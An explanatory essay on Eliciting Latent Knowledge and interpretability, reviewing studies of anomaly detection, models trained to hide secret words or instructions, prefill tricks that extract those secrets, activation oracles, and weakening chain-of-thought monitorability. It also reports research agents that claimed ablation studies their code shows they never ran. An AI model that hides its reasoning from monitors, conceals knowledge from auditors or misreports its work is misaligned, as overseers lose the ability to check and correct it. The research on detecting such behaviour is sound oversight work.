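However, a detector could do this just from the absence of the name Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for characters who behave like Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from four of the Alice-like names and were tested on twelve new names of each type. This setup made detection harder on most of the datasets.

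Many of the detectors use activations alone. They measure how far a new activation lies from the trusted ones, taking into account how much the trusted ones vary. Others use attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one replaced the activations in some part of the network with, say, their average. That is closer to what "mechanism" ought to mean, since it concerns which parts of the network produced the answer. The best scores for detectors that had to judge each new example without studying the test set were:

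| Model | Activations alone | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.762 | 0.737 |

In a progress report on this work with Mistral, EleutherAI found that detection was more accurate using activations than using attribution patching, and that adding attribution patching to activations did not significantly improve it. Attribution patching did notably better on one dataset, about whether one sentence implies another.

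The averages hide large differences between tasks. Detection was often nearly perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than chance, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. On some other datasets, Llama had barely learned to do so, so there was little to detect. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that high-stakes uses will probably need better methods.

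An AUROC of 0.85 means that a normal example looks more suspicious than one of Bob's in about 15% of comparisons. That falls far short of the one-in-a-million false alarm rate Xu described on AXRP. However, these detectors look for statistical outliers and contain no explanation in ARC's sense. Their failures are evidence against a simpler substitute for ARC's proposal, but they don't test the proposal itself. The experiments also don't test the hard case, because the researchers chose Bob's mistakes and knew the right answers.

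### Models with secrets

Models that conceal something are a different test from Bob's models, which give wrong answers out of habit. Researchers have also made more effort with concealing models to compare interpretability with simply asking. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained 20 models to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it, even when the player guesses correctly. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it.

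The researchers tried two interpretability tools. The logit lens converts activations from partway through the network into the words the model would be likely to produce if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and the hope is that each feature stands for a recognisable concept. The researchers made ten attempts per model with each method.

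| Method | Looks inside? | Models whose word it found at least once | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | No | 0% | 0% |
| Asking with tricks | No | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, before any hints | No | 15% | 2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, after three rounds of play | No | 70% | 57.5% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | No | 95% | 54.5% |
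| Logit lens, one guess | Yes | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | Yes | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | Yes | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | Yes | 55% | 35% |

In the Taboo game, the interpretability tools did much better than direct questions, but a second model that only read the hints did best. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight because a model hiding a real objective wouldn't give clues to it. That's reasonable, but it also means the game can't show that interpretability is needed.

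The way the models were trained may have made the tools look more effective than they are. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues explain that the Taboo models in an earlier draft were trained only on the game, which skewed their activations towards the secret and made interpretability tools "unrealistically effective". The 20 original models were also trained only on the game. For the new study, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

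They also added two kinds of secret. One model acts as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding that makes text look like gibberish, and won't reveal what the instruction says. A smaller model acts as the auditor and has to guess the secret.

When the prompts were ordinary requests, the interpretability tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. When the prompts were direct demands for the secret, black-box methods that supply the first few words of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish worked best. They succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and the encoded instruction. The best interpretability tool scored 52% on the instruction. Neither approach did well on the Taboo word, where the best interpretability tool scored 4%.

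The interpretability tools struggled with these prompts partly because a model can refuse to answer without recalling its secret, so on many attempts there was nothing in the activations to find. This matters for ELK, which aims to elicit knowledge that a model is *using*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* mentions prompts that would make the model recall the word before refusing, but considers them unfair because they would favour the interpretability tools. One could argue that such prompts are fair, because a real auditor could choose whatever prompt worked best with their tools, and the SmartVault's owner wants to look inside the predictor while it is predicting what will happen to the diamond.

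These secrets were also fairly shallow. A Taboo model that wouldn't complete "My secret is:" with the English word often revealed it when the researchers both wrote the start of the answer and asked for the word in another language. The design is a good test of concealment, since the model knows the secret and has a reason to hide it. But it doesn't test the hard case at all, because anyone can understand that the secret word is "gold".

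### Putting activations into words

The logit lens produces a list of words that someone still has to interpret. A more direct approach is to train a language model to read activations and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model they want to study. They prompt the copy with a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, they add an activation from the original model, rescaled to match the size of the copy's own activation there. The copy then answers in ordinary language.

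They trained the copy on about a million examples. In most of them, the copy had to predict the text before or after the point where the activation came from. In the rest, it had to say what instructions the original model had received or answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. They then tested the copy on the secret-keeping models, which had not been used in its training.

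On prompts that demanded the secret, the oracle found 21% of the Taboo words, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. It scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on the Taboo word and the user's gender, but remained far behind it on the instruction. The oracle needed only one question per attempt, whereas the earlier tools needed procedures built for each task.

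An activation oracle is nearly the same as the reporter described in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", and it has the same problem. It could reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer as any reader of that text would, which would make it a human simulator.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracle does more than reconstruct the prompt. They trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. An oracle that merely reconstructed the prompt would have only the name to work from. For the open models, accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. So the oracle reads some information that isn't in the text, but not much. The test also can't rule out an oracle that reads what the model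 knows about ordinary matters but gives human opinion on other questions.

A more immediate problem is that the oracles often guess wrong. They weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they answer even when they have little evidence. They also don't show how they reached an answer, which Karvonen and colleagues describe as trading mechanistic understanding for a simpler tool. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that in one test of published oracles on safety tasks, about half of their free-text answers were too generic to check.

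It is also hard to interpret an oracle's failure to mention a concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and separates whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words. If such an oracle doesn't mention tampering, the vault's owner can't conclude that there wasn't any.

Researchers are still changing the design. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model itself, with direct access to the model's internal state, instead of using a separate reader. Others already use oracles as research tools. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes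 it is being tested or is in real use. They ask with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tends to pick the last one.

ELK is about eliciting what a model knows about the outside world, such as where the diamond is. Whether a model thinks it is being tested is also well worth knowing, but that is a fact about the model itself. Most tests of oracles use secrets and habits that researchers have trained into a model, because the researchers then know the right answers. A good score on these tests is only indirect evidence that an oracle would report a fact about the world that its makers had got wrong.

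### The easy case

All these tools would be easier to apply if networks stored each concept separately. In the easiest case that Christiano and colleagues describe, a single neuron represents whether the diamond is there. Some neurons do have a recognisable function, such as those in image networks that respond to curves. Many others seem to mix unrelated concepts, and researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts.

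An autoencoder can sometimes come close to the easy case. In the Taboo model whose secret word was "smile", Cywiński and colleagues found a single feature that corresponded to the word and was strongly active at several points in a reply that never used the word. Finding such a feature is harder without already knowing the word. Across the 20 models, the most active feature pointed to the right word in only 12% of attempts.

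A secret word is also simple for a network to store, whereas the diamond's location might depend on hundreds of neurons or features. Even if each had a clear and narrow role, a researcher would still need to find the right way to combine them.

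## Should interpretability researchers adopt this goal?

The mixed scores don't settle whether ELK is a good goal for interpretability, because researchers can sensibly aim at something their tools can't do yet. Someone might reject the goal, or accept it but doubt that interpretability will ever reach it. The best-known critiques are mostly about interpretability in general, and they apply only partly to ELK.

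EleutherAI has made ELK one of its projects because it expects that people won't always be able to check what smarter models claim. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, co-wrote both of the studies by Cywiński and colleagues in which models withhold information. The studies tested interpretability tools by using them to search for that information.

A forum writer who recasts ELK in a logician's terms accepts about half of it. The writer argues that a reporter that tells people the truth about the vault has to correct the predictor's mistakes as well as translate its beliefs, so building it amounts to automating science. Building a reporter that only tells people what the predictor believes, mistakes included, means automating mechanistic interpretability. The writer prefers this second project and thinks it may be enough to tell whether an AI is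 trying to do what people want. Experts would interpret pieces of the network, starting with small ones, and the reporter would learn to give the same answers. The experts would begin early in training, while the network is simple, and follow each concept from its first appearance.

The choice is less stark than this suggests, because "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" already defines the direct translator by what the predictor knows. The proposal also needs experts who can interpret the pieces correctly. The writer concedes that the reporter would copy any mistake these experts make consistently, so it might simulate an interpretability researcher, much as earlier reporters simulated an onlooker.

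Settling for beliefs has another drawback, which the writer illustrates with jade. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a vault's owner then has a lump of jadeite, and the AI plans to turn it into nephrite. If the owner asks whether the jade is still there, the reporter answers yes. If jadeite was what mattered, the owner has lost it without being told. A better reporter would warn that its answer leaves out something the owner has no concept for. But as AI systems get further ahead of people, more and more answers would include this warning, and people would have to either trust the AI blindly or restrict it to plans they understand.

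### A score to aim at

The practical case for ELK starts from how easy it is to believe a wrong interpretation. In the AXRP episode *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the interpretability researcher Peter Hase said that working out what a feature stands for is "an art" and "hardly a science." He explained that people look at perhaps five or ten examples that activate the feature and a similar number that don't, then try to say what the first group has in common.

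Researchers used a technique called causal tracing to find the layers where a language model stores a fact, such as which country Paris is the capital of. They then edited the model to change the fact, and the editing worked so well that their explanation of where the fact was stored looked right. Hase and colleagues later checked whether the layer that tracing picked out for each fact was also the best layer to edit, and found zero correlation. Only this comparison with something measurable showed that the explanation was wrong.

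ELK offers that kind of comparison. If researchers have planted a fact in a model, they can check whether a report of that fact is correct, no matter how convincing the explanation for the report is.

This matters more now that AI agents do some of the research. According to the talk summary *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the bottleneck shifted in 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. For example, agents claimed to have done ablation studies, which remove part of a network to see what changes, when their code showed they hadn't. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that simple forms of automation may only help with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. "Find the secret word" is such an objective, unlike "understand this network". But agents could keep raising their score for a long time without getting closer to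 solving the cases nobody can check.

A more recent reason to want ELK is that AI systems may be getting harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought to watch for trouble. That works less well if a model can do the hard part of its reasoning without writing it down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

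凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had only solved problems that would take about six minutes at most. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

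If a model doesn't write down its steps, the only record of them is in its activations. This makes ELK more valuable but no easier. A maths problem is a mild example because people can check the answer without seeing the working, whereas the vault's owner can't check the answer either.

### Explanations or answers?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose explanation as the goal instead, writing that interpretability researchers "are in the explanation business". They don't discuss ELK, but on their account it could be at most a by-product of explanation.

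They call the goal explanatory faithfulness. They define an explanation as an algorithm that someone could in principle run, and that gives intermediate values *s*ᵢ for each layer *i* of the network. The explanation is faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that these values closely match the network's actual activations *x*ᵢ. Matching the outputs isn't enough, because two different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

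They also require explanations to trace causes from beginning to end. A probe that always reported the diamond's location correctly would not count as an explanation, because it would show that the activations vary with the location but not how the network computed the location or used it. The same objection applies to activation oracles.

But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the best explanation depends on what the person asking wants to do with it. Someone who needs a guarantee about a critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly, and even how to measure precision depends on the purpose. So researchers committed to faithfulness still need a way to choose which questions to ask, and ELK provides one. A faithful account of every layer would be little use to the owner if it left the state of the diamond unclear.

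The two goals can also fail separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider whether networks might rely on "alien concepts", which people could never understand. If many important concepts are alien, the project of explaining networks may well fail. They conjecture that there are few or none, and leave the arguments for later work. An honest reporter could in principle still answer "it's gone" even if the reasoning behind that answer relied on alien concepts. But such a reporter is difficult to get, and perhaps the surest way to tell it from a human simulator would be a faithful explanation of how it arrives at its answers. Faithfulness therefore seems more useful as a check on ELK than as a replacement for it.

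### How reliable does a reporter have to be?

Nanda, who has worked on hidden knowledge, doubts in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check the results against, and a failure to find deception doesn't prove that there is none. Nanda is no more confident in methods that only observe behaviour, because a sufficiently intelligent system can get around them.

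The post is about deception, but these reasons carry over to ELK, which requires that the reporter *never* give an answer the model unambiguously knows is worse than another. A participant in the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* sees no very plausible story in which mechanistic interpretability strongly solves ELK, but still calls the field a reasonable bet for some resources. The participant also lists ELK among the core problems, so this is not an argument for dropping the goal.

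Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, makes the harsher claim that "Auditing deception with interp is out of reach", but some of the arguments for it lose their force when applied to ELK. Segerie points out that if a feature responds to guns, the model might be dangerous or might just be able to recognise a dangerous gun, but ELK is only meant to find out what the model recognises. Segerie also quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on models that would deceive people in the right circumstances but have no plan to do so yet, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for being in a jungle. A tool that looks for a plan would find nothing in such a model. In the SmartVault, though, the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so the information is there when the owner asks.

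Segerie's broader complaint that people could probably do whatever they want to do with interpretability better without it does apply. Black-box methods beat the interpretability tools in some of the secret-keeping experiments, which lends the complaint some support.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the explanations researchers want may not exist. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph. They argue that a compressed account would also lose the rare cases, which are often where the risks are. They also cite past disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. Other researchers found a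 clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset.

This critique is also about interpretability in general. ELK doesn't require anyone to summarise a whole model, because the owner wants one answer about one diamond. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual circuits, and a reporter could use such patterns. Their point about rare cases is a stronger objection to ELK, because undetectable tampering is a rare case, and a reporter could be accurate on average and still miss it.

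Nanda's response to unreliable tools is to use several at once. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda called probes a "really boring technique" that works, and said safety needs a portfolio of methods. Suppose, for illustration, that one monitor reads an AI's actions and catches 80% of thefts, and a probe catches half of those the monitor misses. Together they catch 90%, so the probe helps even though it is unreliable on the difficult thefts.

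However, this assumes that nothing is searching for plans the reporter misjudges. In the SmartVault, the owner wants to use the reporter's answers to choose between plans. If the reporter misses one theft in a thousand and the search considers a million thefts, about a thousand will get past it, and the search may well choose one. Segerie quotes a short version of this worry: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A reporter that is right most of the time could be useful for checking plans that someone has chosen on other grounds, but using it to choose the plans would be much less safe.

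### Does a network believe anything?

A network may also have no beliefs to report. Hase discussed this possibility with Filan as a question about language models in general. On one view, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a belief is just stored information that helps to explain behaviour when combined with desires. Hase and colleagues use a stricter definition, on which the information must also be aimed at truth, so tracks in the snow don't count as a belief even though they carry information about a passing wolf.

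Neither definition is easy to apply. An AI that leaves the vault open may believe there are no thieves around, or it may not care about the diamond. Filan mentioned the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, a mathematical result showing that one can change an agent's probabilities and preferences together without changing its behaviour. Language models add another complication because they may answer as an educated liberal would when a question is asked one way, and as a conservative expert would when it is asked another way. The answers look inconsistent, but the model may be "modeling what other people would say in response to your question", as Hase put it.

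That is almost a description of the human simulator. It restates the problem that ELK poses, so it doesn't seem like a reason to abandon ELK. Hase also suggested making progress by holding a model's desires fixed, giving it more evidence about the world, and seeing whether its behaviour changes as it should if the model were tracking the truth. But researchers don't yet know what language models treat as evidence.

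The forum writer who split ELK in two makes a more fundamental argument, which treats training a reporter as a search for a dictionary that links human words to parts of the predictor. The only feedback comes from people's answers, so any dictionary that makes those answers true will pass training. Such a dictionary might link "diamond" to the part of the network that represents diamonds, or to the part that represents eggs, with the rest of the vocabulary scrambled to match. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. A reporter's answers could therefore be faithful translations by its own dictionary and still only repeat what people already thought.

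Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can match a network to almost any algorithm for its task. This is a concrete version of the same problem, so researchers can't dismiss the scrambled dictionaries as too exotic to worry about.

A better reply is that a dictionary has to do more than fit the answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three conditions for saying that activations represent something. Applied to the diamond's location, they are:

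- One can train a probe to read the location from the activations.
- Removing that information makes the predictor worse at its task.
- Replacing it with the corresponding information from a run in which the diamond is gone makes the predictor more likely to act as if the diamond were gone.

The egg dictionary would probably fail the last test, because the wrong things would change in the predicted video. These tests don't require a theory of belief, and they resemble the list of signs that Christiano and colleagues use instead of a definition of knowledge.

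The conditions aren't enough by themselves, since Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps passed similar tests. The forum writer suggests using history as well. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because people gave the planet that name in 1846 and others passed it on. Similarly, a record of when a concept first appeared in training, and what the network was learning at the time, might rule out dictionaries that happen to fit only the finished network.

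### Planning for the worst case

ELK's worst-case standard requires a method to work even on a network whose concepts nobody would recognise. Real networks may never be like that. Hase described an idea, associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, that small networks rely on crude shortcuts but better ones may develop more human-like concepts, because solving harder problems requires them. Interpretability would then become easier as models improved, and researchers who had spent years on the worst case would have prepared for something that didn't happen. But Hase warned against assuming that models use only concepts that translate easily into human ones.

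Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards work it can test on existing models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to measuring "progress with empirical feedback on proxy tasks", which are measurable stand-ins for safety goals. The team advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and to design new ones only when those have failed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model knew that it was being tested. Adding to the model's activations worked better there than more complex methods.

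The DeepMind team's change of direction is hard to reconcile with ARC's rules, though it wasn't a verdict on ELK. The team counts a method that helps with every model in use today as progress, but in ARC's game between builder and breaker, a single imaginary predictor is enough to defeat that method. Interpretability researchers have learned much of what they know by experimenting on real networks and finding that their assumptions were wrong, as Hase did with causal tracing. A rule that rejects imperfect methods at the start would give them fewer chances to do that.

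Still, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the DeepMind team's approach, warns that, under Goodhart's law, the more people optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it was supposed to track. In the Taboo game, for example, a team that cared only about the score would stop looking inside the model and guess the word from the model's hints.

As the SmartVault example shows, such a task leaves out cases where people would give the wrong label but the model represents the right one. Mallen and colleagues came close to such cases with Alice and Bob, using ordinary language models and without first needing a method that works on every conceivable predictor.

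Interpretability researchers can use ELK's tests without accepting its worst-case standard. The standard matters more when someone wants to rely on a method for models more capable than any they have tested, because a high score on today's models is only weak evidence that the method will work for concepts those models don't have.
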